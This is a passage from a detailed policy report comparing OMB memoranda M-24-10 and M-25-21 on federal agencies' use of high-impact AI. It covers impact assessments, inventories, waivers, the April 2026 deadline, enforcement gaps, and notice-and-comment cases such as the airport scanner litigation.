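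M-25-21 has no such test. An agency must describe any information about protected classes in the data and any measures it plans to take against harms such as unlawful discrimination. After launch, it must watch, "where feasible", for effects that may violate civil rights law. A careful tester would still split the results by age, but a hurried one could report only the 4.8 per cent figure and plausibly claim to have met the testing requirement.

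*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the two memoranda. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum and so has a stake in its reputation, but she and Selbst give the Trump version a good deal of credit. They concede that some of the cuts to provisions on discrimination could be tidying up, because OMB merged two categories of AI and no longer needed to state some duties twice, but they think a deliberate weakening is more likely. OMB removed the words "equity" and "bias" and replaced a specific duty to reduce disparities with a general one to "implement appropriate mitigations".

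The administration's view of discrimination law makes the change more important. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. In a 2025 executive order, President Trump declared that the doctrine violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst reply that this is not the law as it stands, and that disparate impact matters far more for algorithms than intentional discrimination does. With the ranking tool, for example, nobody set out to flag pensioners. An official who shares the president's view could find the gap between 4 and 12 per cent, conclude that nobody had intended it, and record that there was no unlawful discrimination to correct.

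### What OMB kept, softened and cut

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data, in detail | Purpose, data, impacts and costs, in less detail | Kept, but shortened |
| Testing before launch | In conditions close to real use; agencies should not use AI that fails to show its benefits | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes | Softened |
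| Independent review | Covers the assessment and the test results | Covers the assessment | Softened |
| Monitoring | Human review and new tests at least yearly | Periodic tests and human review, where feasible | Softened |
| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the tool | The same | Kept |
| Human oversight | Required, with a fail-safe where immediate intervention is impracticable | Required, with a fail-safe where practicable | Kept |
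| Differences between groups | Test for them and reduce harmful ones | Describe data on protected classes; watch for legal violations | Mostly cut |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Required | Not required | Cut |
| Opt-out | Required where practicable, except for fraud detection and some other uses | Not required outside pilots | Cut |
| Appeals | Human review and possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate | Kept |
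| Public consultation | Consult affected communities and seek feedback | Offer a way to submit feedback, where appropriate | Softened |

Not every cut would affect the ranking tool. M-24-10 never required an opt-out for tools used solely to detect fraud, presumably because people committing fraud would use it to avoid detection. Losing the opt-out could matter much more for a tool that helped decide ordinary applications.

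Notice is different, because M-24-10 called for it in fraud decisions, though agencies could delay it where telling someone at once would harm an active investigation. In March 2025, before OMB issued the new memorandum, the ACLU and other civil society groups urged OMB to keep both the notice to "negatively affected individuals" and the plain-language entries in the inventory (ACLU, 2025). OMB kept only the inventory, and a claimant waiting for money is unlikely to search it for the reason.

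The change to consultation is less obvious. Under M-24-10, OMB expected an agency to consider consulting civil society groups, academics or other experts, though not the people it was investigating. A legal aid office, for example, might have explained the pensioners' paperwork before launch. Under M-25-21, the agency can wait for the office to find and fill in a feedback form. OMB still suggests public hearings and requests for comment, but it no longer lists outreach to federal employees' groups and unions.

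M-24-10 asked agencies that couldn't measure a benefit in numbers to show that AI suited the task better than "alternative strategies". M-25-21 asks only for a comparison with the existing process, which could greatly affect the decision about whether to build the tool at all. If investigators now open claims in order of arrival, almost any ranking will improve on that. A simple rule, such as checking claims that share a bank account, might find as much fraud with fewer mistakes, but the agency would not have to consider it.

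Friedler and Selbst are unsure how much to infer from this kind of trimming. OMB cut the memorandum from about 14,700 words to 9,700, but the first version had to explain a new task to agencies. By 2025, officials who had already written assessments may have needed less instruction. This is a reasonable defence of the shorter text, at least for agencies with experienced staff, though it gives a new reviewer less to hold a colleague to.

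Like other observers, they find the continuity more striking than the changes. *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, also from 2025, names only two areas of disagreement, protections for equity and notice to individuals. The longer article describes the second change as a move towards managing risk and away from individual rights. The European Union's AI Act also groups safety and fundamental rights under "high risk", so the approach isn't unique to this administration. But the approach makes claimants depend more on the agency's own staff to notice problems.

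### Who reviews, who signs and who can read it

Under M-25-21, the independent reviewer works for the agency and could have the same boss as the people who built the tool. M-24-10 also relied on internal review, but assigned it to the Chief AI Officer, an oversight board or an office that already did testing. A junior analyst in a neighbouring office might meet M-25-21's independence requirement and still be reluctant to criticise a project that the agency's head has announced.

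Internal review also has advantages. An outsider might need months to learn how the claims office works, while a colleague may already know about the county where the investigators used to sit. Some agencies have also gone beyond the minimum. According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), the Transportation Department has a committee that advises its chief AI officer on safety, rights and security, and reports its findings to the department's AI governance board. Officials would find it harder to ignore a committee like this than a single reviewer's comment.

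M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who answer for the programme's results. The number of uses is a practical reason to delegate. Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses, so a single senior official who signed for each once a year would have to review about four a week, and would probably end up signing whatever the staff had prepared. A claims office manager would at least understand the file. But that manager may also have a stake in approving the tool, having asked for it, promised savings from it and inherited a backlog of unread claims. A sensible arrangement would let such managers sign for routine tools, but refer the file to a more senior official when the reviewer objects. M-25-21 permits this but doesn't require it.

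OMB also does not require agencies to publish their assessments. The Labor Department told OMB in its compliance plan that it keeps its impact assessment forms in a "secure repository" and continually reviews them. Some secrecy is justified for the ranking tool, because a full account of its inputs would help people cheat. The agency could still publish the error rates for each age group, which would be very useful to the legal aid office without helping fraudsters much.

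### What the 2025 inventory shows

Das and colleagues found that in 2025 agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9 per cent of the total. Veterans Affairs left 94 of those blanks, and all the other agencies together left eight.

An agency that left an answer blank may still have written an assessment, because agencies fill in the inventory separately and don't attach the assessment to it. Veterans Affairs also left other boxes empty that it had filled in a year earlier, which suggests a problem with how it completed the form. And agencies published these entries before the April 2026 deadline for documenting the minimum practices. Veterans Affairs later completed its answers for most of the uses and moved the others to categories that didn't require answers. But it could have written some of the assessments that spring, so these changes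 don't show what it had done by January.

The linked entries have the same limitation. Agencies had to answer the question about impact assessments in both 2024 and 2025 for 26 uses. They answered it in both years for 17 of them and only in 2024 for the other 9. The counts were the same for the question about independent review. Someone may have skipped a whole block of questions, but there is no way to confirm that from the public file.

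Completed answers are often not much more informative. Homeland Security wrote of a deployed résumé-screening tool that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". M-25-21 requires the assessment before deployment, although agencies still had a few months to make existing tools comply. In many of its entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by referring to its own governance practices. Those answers may be true, but readers can't tell from them whether an assessment was thorough or careless.

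A better entry described a model that assesses passengers for security risks. Homeland Security acknowledged that the model could miss threats, flag harmless people, and "disproportionately target certain types of travelers". The department did not explain who reviews a flagged traveller or how anyone would notice a missed threat. Even so, this admission tells readers more than a general assurance would, and it would be unfortunate if criticism discouraged agencies from being candid.

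The answers on training are weaker still. Operator training was established for 18.1 per cent of uses, most of them at Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. Justice listed training as in progress in every entry, and Veterans Affairs left every entry blank. Some of these operators may have had training that nobody recorded. But missing records don't explain the Justice answers, because the department reported that training for tools already in use was unfinished. None of the entries with established training described what operators learn about when to override the AI.

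### Whether assessments change decisions

An agency could complete all seven parts of an assessment and launch the tool exactly as planned. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the most useful changes may not appear in any public record. If an engineer removes claimants' addresses from the ranking tool after reading a draft assessment, the final assessment may not mention that the tool ever used them.

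Environmental reviews offer a longer record, since the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the effects of major projects since 1970. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency can find serious harm and go ahead anyway. Yet reviews have influenced some large decisions. James Watkins, energy secretary under the first President Bush, told Congress in 1992 that environmental review had kept his department from being pushed into choosing the wrong technology for a new reactor to make tritium for nuclear weapons. The department shelved the reactor that year. The end of the Cold War had also reduced the need for it, so the review probably helped mainly by delaying a commitment until circumstances had changed.

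Privacy assessments have a more mixed history. In February 2014, Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to offer it access to a national database of licence plate sightings, but Homeland Security cancelled the request after public criticism. The agency tried again in 2015 with new limits on how far back officers could search, which it recorded in a published privacy impact assessment. But the criticism came before the assessment, and an unpublished assessment probably would not have had the same effect.

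Outsiders had leverage in both systems that they lack over AI assessments. Agencies publish major environmental reviews in draft, and opponents can sue if an agency ignores an important effect. The threat of a lawsuit gives officials a reason to address weak sections, though it also encourages them to write very long documents. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so the main pressure has to come from a reviewer, a supervisor or OMB.

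OMB is badly placed to apply it. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB's single technology office could not oversee thousands of AI uses, and that its staff are unlikely to know enough about medicine, policing and benefits to judge them all. OMB therefore has to require steps that it can easily check, such as a signed assessment of the ranking tool, although it cannot tell from the signature whether anyone thought hard about the pensioners.

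Canada has tried to leave less of the assessment to officials' judgement by using a scored questionnaire. Since 2019, a government directive has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. Officials answer questions about matters such as the stakes, the technology and whether a decision can be reversed, and the answers produce a risk score. Measures to reduce the risk can lower the score. The score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review, notice, human oversight and training.

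The level also determines who must approve the system. An assistant deputy minister can approve the two lower levels, the head of the department must approve the third, and only the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, can approve the fourth. Departments must publish the assessments. Canada thus avoids two of the weak points in M-25-21, because riskier tools need approval from more senior officials and outsiders can read the reasoning.

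But scoring also creates problems. Many questions include a box for an explanation, but what officials write there doesn't affect the score. Friedler and Selbst also note that a department can offset one kind of risk with a measure against another. The benefits agency, for example, might earn points for good documentation, which doesn't help a claimant who has been evicted during a delay. Apart from requiring approval, Canada's system has no firm barrier to deployment, whereas a US agency must stop using a high-impact tool that doesn't meet the minimum practices. Friedler and Selbst don't say that either approach is better. They suggest that Canada's is probably easier to complete, which may make officials more willing to do it, but that it leads to less consistent safeguards.

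There seems to be little public evidence that the Canadian assessment has led a department to drop or redesign a system. The available research shows more about what departments disclose. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, which is separate from the assessment and was published in November 2025. They found that the entries emphasised technical features and efficiency but gave little information about training, uncertainty or the judgement of the people using the systems. They warn that such disclosure can become a "performative compliance exercise", in which the public can see a system but cannot challenge it.

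That criticism suggests that publication alone won't produce candid answers, although it concerns the register and doesn't show that the impact assessments are empty. The US inventory has the same gaps, and Das and colleagues cite research which found that developers documenting AI models were least likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation, where an organisation has to admit that its product might fail. Officials have little reason to be frank about the ranking tool if a frank answer only delays the launch. They would have more reason if the person who signs had to respond in writing to each of the reviewer's objections.

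## Exemptions, waivers and the April 2026 deadline

An agency that accepts that its AI is high-impact can still lawfully use it without following all seven minimum practices if it runs the tool as a pilot or its Chief AI Officer waives a practice. The practices don't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI inside national security systems.

### Pilots, waivers and national security

Vought attaches four conditions to the pilot exemption. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify that it may go ahead. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also apply the minimum practices where practicable.

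Suppose the benefits agency tries its fraud-ranking tool on 5,000 claims in one office for three months. A pilot is sensible because a test on old claims can't show how investigators behave once they see a score, and the agency may decide to drop the tool. But the claimants are real, and receiving rent money late harms them just as much during a pilot. The opt-out probably wouldn't help them, since officials could reasonably decide not to let anyone opt out of fraud screening.

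M-25-21 doesn't specify how large or long a pilot can be, and agencies don't have to publish the certification. But the inventory form has a field for a pilot's start date, so a reader could notice one that had been running for three years.

A waiver is narrower because it lifts particular practices for one application, where following them would make people less safe overall or unacceptably impede critical work. For example, switching off a hospital infection alert that works well until all staff have finished their training might harm patients. The Chief AI Officer must reconsider the waiver if the conditions of use change significantly. OMB told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April 2026. An agency that keeps the AI use secret must still publish how many of its uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each.

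The national security exclusion depends on the system that contains the AI. Federal law defines a national security system as one that handles classified information or directly supports intelligence, military command, weapons or similar missions, but not routine work such as payroll. Intelligence agencies don't have to apply the minimum practices to any of their AI, although OMB encourages them to. This exemption covers intelligence offices inside civilian departments such as Homeland Security and the Treasury. The Transportation Department (2026) wrote the exclusion for national security systems into its own AI policy in July.

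The Defense Department as a whole is not exempt. If it used AI to screen applicants for civilian office jobs, it would probably have to apply the minimum practices. But it doesn't have to list individual uses in a public inventory, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had applied them.

OMB points out that other policies govern national security systems, so the exclusion doesn't leave them without rules. Those rules have also been changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes certain Biden-era restrictions, according to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum also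 calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting advanced models from foreign adversaries. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy law as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

### What agencies did by 3 April

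M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to document that their high-impact uses followed the minimum practices. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" the AI functions of any use that didn't comply. The agency using the ranking tool would have to switch off the scores and open claims in order of arrival, while the rest of the claims system kept running.

M-25-21 doesn't offer the extensions that M-24-10 allowed, so an agency that missed the April 2026 deadline had to stop using the AI, waive any required practice it hadn't implemented, or conclude that the practices didn't apply.

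For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their inventories.

| Agency | What it reported or posted | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answers on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment | How good the safeguards were |
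| Labor | Full compliance; it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Which uses it had stopped |
| NASA | Compliance for its one high-impact use | Its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and independent review as not completed |
| State | One high-impact pilot retired; two other uses met some requirements | Whether either use had an appeal process |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A records system reclassified as not high-impact; checks on other uses under way | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
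| Energy | Two Copilot uses reclassified as not high-impact | Why it had changed its mind |
| General Services Administration | No need to terminate any use | Which uses were high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory | Whether their high-impact uses complied |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the deadline worked. In January, the department had left the potential impacts of 94 deployed uses blank. It now has completed answers for 90 uses and has taken four out of deployment, which also adds up to 94, so it seems to have gone through the whole list. The 90 include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed error could be serious. Labor's statement also suggests that the rule stopped some AI, but the department named no examples, and its new inventory lists only one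 high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

Even at Veterans Affairs, the rule affected fewer than half of the 215 high-impact uses, because most were not fully deployed. The department listed 367 uses in all (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*).

The reclassifications at Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency support the view that agencies avoided the deadline, because the new labels exempted the AI without anyone having to change it. But the new labels may well be right. Energy's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and an assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents doesn't usually decide anyone's rights or safety. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted officials to review the labels, but they could have changed them either to avoid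 the deadline or to correct ratings that were too cautious.

NASA's answer is harder to defend. A spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but according to the inventory NASA had just posted, nobody had completed an independent review. The impact assessment must include that review, so either the entry was wrong or the use didn't comply.

The five departments that posted nothing may still have done the work. M-25-21 directed agencies to document their practices and be ready to report them to OMB, so a department could have complete files and an outdated web page. But OMB had also told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the deadline, so the departments had at least neglected their reporting. The Justice Department's safeguards may also have been unfinished. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that some of the department's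 agencies had not completed the required assessments and described the work as in progress.

Homeland Security had a better excuse than most agencies because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown didn't excuse the department from its legal obligations, since people had known about the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology added that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024. Agencies did have time to prepare, but a shutdown could still explain why a nearly finished assessment wasn't completed.

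Later that month, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) published a retrospective by Anex-Ries on the first year of M-25-21. The group summarised the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" and wrote that agencies were adopting AI rapidly, but often with fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressures. This diagnosis fits the results at the deadline fairly well, and it allows for causes other than officials trying to dodge the rules. An agency that has lost staff may miss a deadline even if it wants to comply. But Anex-Ries is also the main outside critic in FedScoop's coverage, so the retrospective and the news reports are not independent of each other.

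### Why there are so few waivers

Very few agencies seem to have used a waiver. FedScoop found that most inventories don't mention waivers, and that a few list them as a possible answer that the agency never chose. The Energy Department was one of the only agencies with a waiver in use.

That waiver is for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department wrote that its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. But the department also classified the tool as not high-impact, and such tools don't need a waiver. The officer may have been cautious, or someone may have changed the classification later. Either way, the example is weak evidence of how willing officials are to waive safeguards for a risky tool.

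The low number of waivers could mean that agencies are following the practices. But agencies may also have little need for waivers, because the practices don't apply to a tool classified as not high-impact. Agencies classified 110 presumed high-impact uses this way in the 2025 inventory. A waiver must also be for one particular system, while the Office of Personnel Management's hiring memo gives every agency a reason to treat whole kinds of software as not high-impact.

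Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers might become more common as agencies refine their approach, and that they could indicate how risk management is actually going. An increase would not necessarily be a bad sign. An agency that waives the appeal process for its ranking tool has still acknowledged that the tool is high-impact, kept the other six practices, and attached a senior official's name to the exception. If it instead reclassified the tool as not high-impact, claimants would lose more protections, and the public would probably find out less.

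### Homeland Security's July update

Homeland Security posted its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department has more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages and had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. If the safeguards had been in place since April, the department was only late with its paperwork, but otherwise it should have switched off the tools that lacked them in the meantime. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

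The department also retired four uses. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired the Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. It also retired a résumé-screening tool it had deployed only in January. The Coast Guard retired a tool for spotting people in distress in the water, and Customs and Border Protection retired a coding assistant previously listed as not yet deployed.

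The Hurricane Score had no appeal process as of January, so the deadline may have led ICE to drop it. But ICE may instead have found the score unhelpful, as Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed. If the Coast Guard gave up a useful tool because the tool's assessment was unfinished, people in the water may be worse off, and a waiver would have been better.

ICE also reclassified a tool that captures and analyses licence plates from deployed to pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It then removed the tool's answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". The change would be legitimate if ICE had cut the programme down to a small trial and the Chief AI Officer had certified it. If officers kept using the tool as before, ICE had only changed the label. ICE gave no justification, so we can't tell from the inventory which happened.

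The department gave reasons for lowering some other classifications but not all of them. It wrote that the Consular Consolidated Database, which officers use with facial recognition to look for visa fraud, worked as an advanced search function and was not a principal basis for any decision. Because that reasoning is public, outsiders can dispute it. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for lowering the classification of a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it deleted the safeguard answers it had given in January. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this perhaps the most troubling entry. M-25-21 requires agencies to justify such decisions publicly, so unless the agency published a justification somewhere else, it did not comply.

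Other changes made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but wrote that an appeal process was not applicable. ICE published a detailed entry for a translation tool, including its risks and how ICE was addressing them. The entry showed that the tool had been in use since June 2025, though the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Bowman praised the disclosure but pointed out that ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year before the public could learn of it.

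### A waiver for the department's own rules

In October 2026 Homeland Security released a new directive on its use of AI that had taken effect in September. The directive lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

The prohibitions date from a version the department issued in the last days of the Biden administration. ExecutiveGov reported that they included a ban on improperly targeting, profiling or discriminating against people because of characteristics such as race or national origin. The new directive also keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or to improperly predict people's emotions or future behaviour.

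Bowman objected that the officer can lift a prohibition with no expiry date, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and without telling Congress or the public. The directive requires a waiver to be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, said any competent officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict with those requirements.

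That limit still matters because M-25-21 is government-wide policy. If the officer waived an impact assessment for a high-impact tool, OMB's conditions would still apply, including the report within 30 days and the yearly recertification. But M-25-21 doesn't list prohibited uses, so OMB's waiver rules don't protect the department's own prohibitions. Bowman's objection is therefore strongest for the bans on surveillance and profiling. Because the word "improper" is open to interpretation, an official could also decide that a surveillance programme was proper and didn't need a waiver.

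FedScoop reported no explanation from the department for the new clause. A department might want a waiver for emergencies, or because a broad ban could block a harmless use that nobody had foreseen, but neither reason requires a waiver with no end date. The chief privacy officer also used to have to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and under the new directive has to ensure only that it complies with them.

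In September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would allow the agency to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said that the agency's AI was subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that its technology office would check any AI in the contract against the directive. There is no sign yet that the Chief AI Officer has waived a prohibition for this contract or any other. But if the technology office found a conflict, ICE could now ask for a waiver instead of changing the programme.

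### Who can enforce M-25-21

OMB can ask agencies for their documentation at any time, including during what M-25-21 calls "periodic accountability reviews". But the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline or keeps using noncompliant AI. There seems to be no public record of OMB ordering an agency to switch off a system or punishing an agency for missing the April deadline. OMB may have pressed agencies in private, which could explain some of the late updates.

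Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, have been more visible. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general examined a case similar to the fraud-ranking tool, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In January the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency left the pilot out of its inventory, and managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed.

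OMB's list includes the detection of fraud against government services, which supports the inspector general's position. But even if that position had prevailed, the agency would not automatically have had to follow all seven practices. If the Chief AI Officer had certified the project as a limited pilot, the agency would have had to apply them only where practicable. That exemption becomes harder to justify as a project grows, and in July the agency announced that it was expanding its work with Palantir.

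The inspector general made six recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency agreed to all of them, and the inspector general will close each one after seeing evidence that the agency has carried it out. Nobody imposed a penalty, and FedScoop did not report that the agency had reclassified or stopped the pilot.

This was at least the third intervention of the year at the same agency. In May, GAO had recommended that it set up procedures for meeting the inventory rules. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no inventories from 2021 through 2024 and posted its first in March 2026. Later in May, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill to make the agency report on its AI every year. GAO can't compel an agency to act on its recommendations, whereas Congress can by passing a law or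 withholding money. But the law already required a yearly report, and this agency had neglected that duty for years.

Larger departments don't always act quickly on auditors' warnings either. In early 2025 Homeland Security's inspector general wrote that weak governance increased the risk that the department's AI would infringe people's rights and safety, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The department still missed the April 2026 deadline for updating its inventory.

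The people affected by a decision have the strongest reason to enforce the practices, but M-25-21 gives them no right to do so. If the benefits agency ran its ranking tool without an impact assessment, a claimant would probably have to sue under another law, such as the Privacy Act or the statute that governs the benefit. OMB did anticipate lawsuits, writing that the rest of the memorandum should stay in force if a court blocked one part.

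## Public notice and comment

A claimant can't enforce M-25-21 in court but may be able to enforce the Administrative Procedure Act. If an agency binds the public with a rule but skips the comment period that the Act requires, people harmed by the rule can sue. Agencies seldom use notice and comment for AI, although it lets outsiders object before a policy takes effect and gives the agency a reason to listen.

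### Four procedures that are easy to confuse

Agencies publish several kinds of notice about software that handles personal information, but only one kind requires the agency to defend its policy against the public's objections.

| Procedure | Trigger | Waiting period | Must the agency answer comments? | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rulemaking | A rule that binds the public | Usually 30 to 60 days for comment, then 30 days before the final rule takes effect | Yes, if they are significant | People whom the rule harms |
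| System of records notice (SORN) | New or changed files that staff retrieve by name or identifier | 30 days for comment on new disclosures outside the agency | No, though OMB expects agencies to consider them | Citizens and permanent residents whom a violation harms |
| Privacy impact assessment (PIA) | New technology that handles identifiable information | None, but the agency must finish it first | There is no comment period | Almost nobody |
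| Paperwork Reduction Act clearance | The same questions to ten or more people | 60 days for comment, then 30 more during OMB's review | The agency must summarise them and its response for OMB | Nobody directly, but agencies can't penalise people for ignoring an unapproved form |

Suppose a legal aid office writes that the fraud-ranking tool will flag honest pensioners because they have several small pensions. In a rulemaking, the agency would have to change the tool or explain why it disagreed, and a court could overturn the rule if the explanation was poor. If the office sent the same letter in response to a SORN, the agency could read it and proceed without responding. Comments under the Paperwork Reduction Act would mostly concern the questions on the claim form, not how the model uses the answers.

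The privacy impact assessment (PIA) requirement is the hardest to enforce. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in 2017 over a presidential commission that had collected voter data without a PIA, and again over a planned census question about citizenship. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against EPIC both times because neither EPIC nor its members had shown the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent.

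### Why agencies rarely make rules about AI

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts whole subjects from notice and comment, including agency management, personnel, benefits and contracts. These exemptions cover the software an agency uses to hire staff, the chatbot it buys, and much of its handling of benefit claims. The Act also exempts internal procedure, statements of policy, and interpretations of existing law. The Office of Personnel Management could therefore send agencies its memo on hiring AI without inviting comment from applicants.

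Congress has closed some of these gaps. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Medicare statute requires comment on some policies that the Administrative Procedure Act would exempt. The Department of Health and Human Services had also voluntarily followed notice-and-comment for grants, benefits and contracts since 1971. It ended that policy in March 2025, arguing that the extra procedure was costly and kept the department from adapting quickly. The change clearly narrowed a check on the department, although it covers far more than AI, and the Medicare requirement still applies.

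Another, practical reason is that an agency may never make a single decision about its AI that looks like a rule. It buys the ranking tool, someone picks a cut-off score in a settings menu, and the vendor updates the model six months later. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that a material change to a model should sometimes count as amending the rule that the model applies, and so require new procedure. For example, if an update pushed a third of one county's claimants above the cut-off, the agency would have to treat it as a change of policy. The idea is appealing, but vendors update models often and a rulemaking takes months or years. Agencies might respond by keeping worse models, or by deciding that very few changes are material.

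### The airport scanner case

The leading case on when an agency must make a rule before using a technology involves airport body scanners. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using them in 2007 on selected passengers who had already passed through a metal detector. The scanners could detect liquids and powders that a metal detector misses, but they produced a crude image of the passenger's unclothed body. After a field test, TSA decided in early 2010 to use them everywhere as the first check. By the end of that year it had 486 scanners at 78 airports.

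In May 2009, more than 30 organisations, including EPIC, asked TSA for a 90-day public rulemaking. TSA answered their concerns about the scanners but ignored the request. They petitioned again in April 2010, and TSA replied that it did not have to make a rule each time it improved its screening. EPIC and two frequent travellers then sued.

TSA claimed three of the Act's exemptions, and the D.C. Circuit rejected them all. Ginsburg's (2011) opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* set out a test for each exemption.

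- A procedural rule may change how people present themselves to an agency, but not their rights or interests. The difference is one of degree, and a large impact does not settle the matter alone. The court asks whether the effect is "sufficiently grave" that the public ought to have a say. Passengers had always had to pass a checkpoint, but an image of the unclothed body intruded on their privacy in a way that a metal detector did not.
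- An interpretive rule explains existing law without substantially changing it. Congress had told TSA to develop and test new scanners, but not to use them on everyone. Ginsburg pointed out that an agency could otherwise issue one very broad regulation and then "interpret" it into any number of specific obligations without ever taking comments.
- A policy statement does not bind anyone. A policy can bind people through its wording or through the way the agency applies it. TSA argued that it could stop using the scanners whenever it liked, but a passenger had to comply with whatever screening was in place on the day.

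EPIC lost its other claims. The Privacy Act did not apply because TSA did not retrieve the images by name, and the ability to link them to names was not enough. The Homeland Security Department's privacy officer had written three privacy assessments, all before TSA extended the scanners to every airport. The court inferred from the officer's silence that the old assessments still sufficed, even though the same facts had decided the notice-and-comment claim against the government.

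But the court let TSA keep using the scanners, because stopping would have disrupted airport security, and told the agency to act promptly. TSA proposed a rule in March 2013, 20 months after the decision. In July 2015, the Rutherford Institute (a civil liberties group) and others went to court because there was still no final rule. TSA issued one in March 2016, nearly five years after the decision.

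By then Congress, rather than the comments, had resolved the worst of the privacy problem. In 2012 it had required software that shows a generic outline instead of the passenger's body, and TSA had withdrawn the scanners that couldn't run it. The final rule largely confirmed that requirement by limiting TSA to scanners with the software. During the rulemaking, TSA also weakened passengers' right to choose a pat-down, which Ginsburg had relied on when finding that the scanners did not violate the Constitution. In December 2015 TSA announced that it could make some passengers use the scanner even if they preferred a pat-down. It made this change in an updated PIA, which it could issue without taking comments.

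### Applying the test to a ranking tool

Under Ginsburg's test, a tool that only reorders claims is probably procedure, because claimants keep the same right to the money. A tool that automatically suspends payments binds people and is much harder to defend without a rule, unless the exemption for benefits applies. A requirement that high scorers attend an interview in person would fall between the two. Like the scanners, it would add a burden to a process that people already had to go through.

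An agency can strengthen its position by telling investigators that they may ignore the score. That instruction also helps it argue that the tool is not high-impact, so one sentence in a manual could help it avoid two checks. But practice matters as well as wording. If investigators acted on 98 of every 100 high scores, a claimant could argue that the tool was binding whatever the manual said. The claimant would have difficulty getting those figures and, unlike the airline passengers who could see the scanner, may never learn that there is a score.

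### The Arkansas care-hours case

Arkansas gives some disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, help at home with tasks such as eating, bathing and dressing. For about 17 years, nurses assessed each person and used judgement to set the weekly hours, commonly up to 56. In 2016 the state's human services department replaced that judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers by their diagnoses and their answers to a questionnaire. Each tier had a fixed number of hours.

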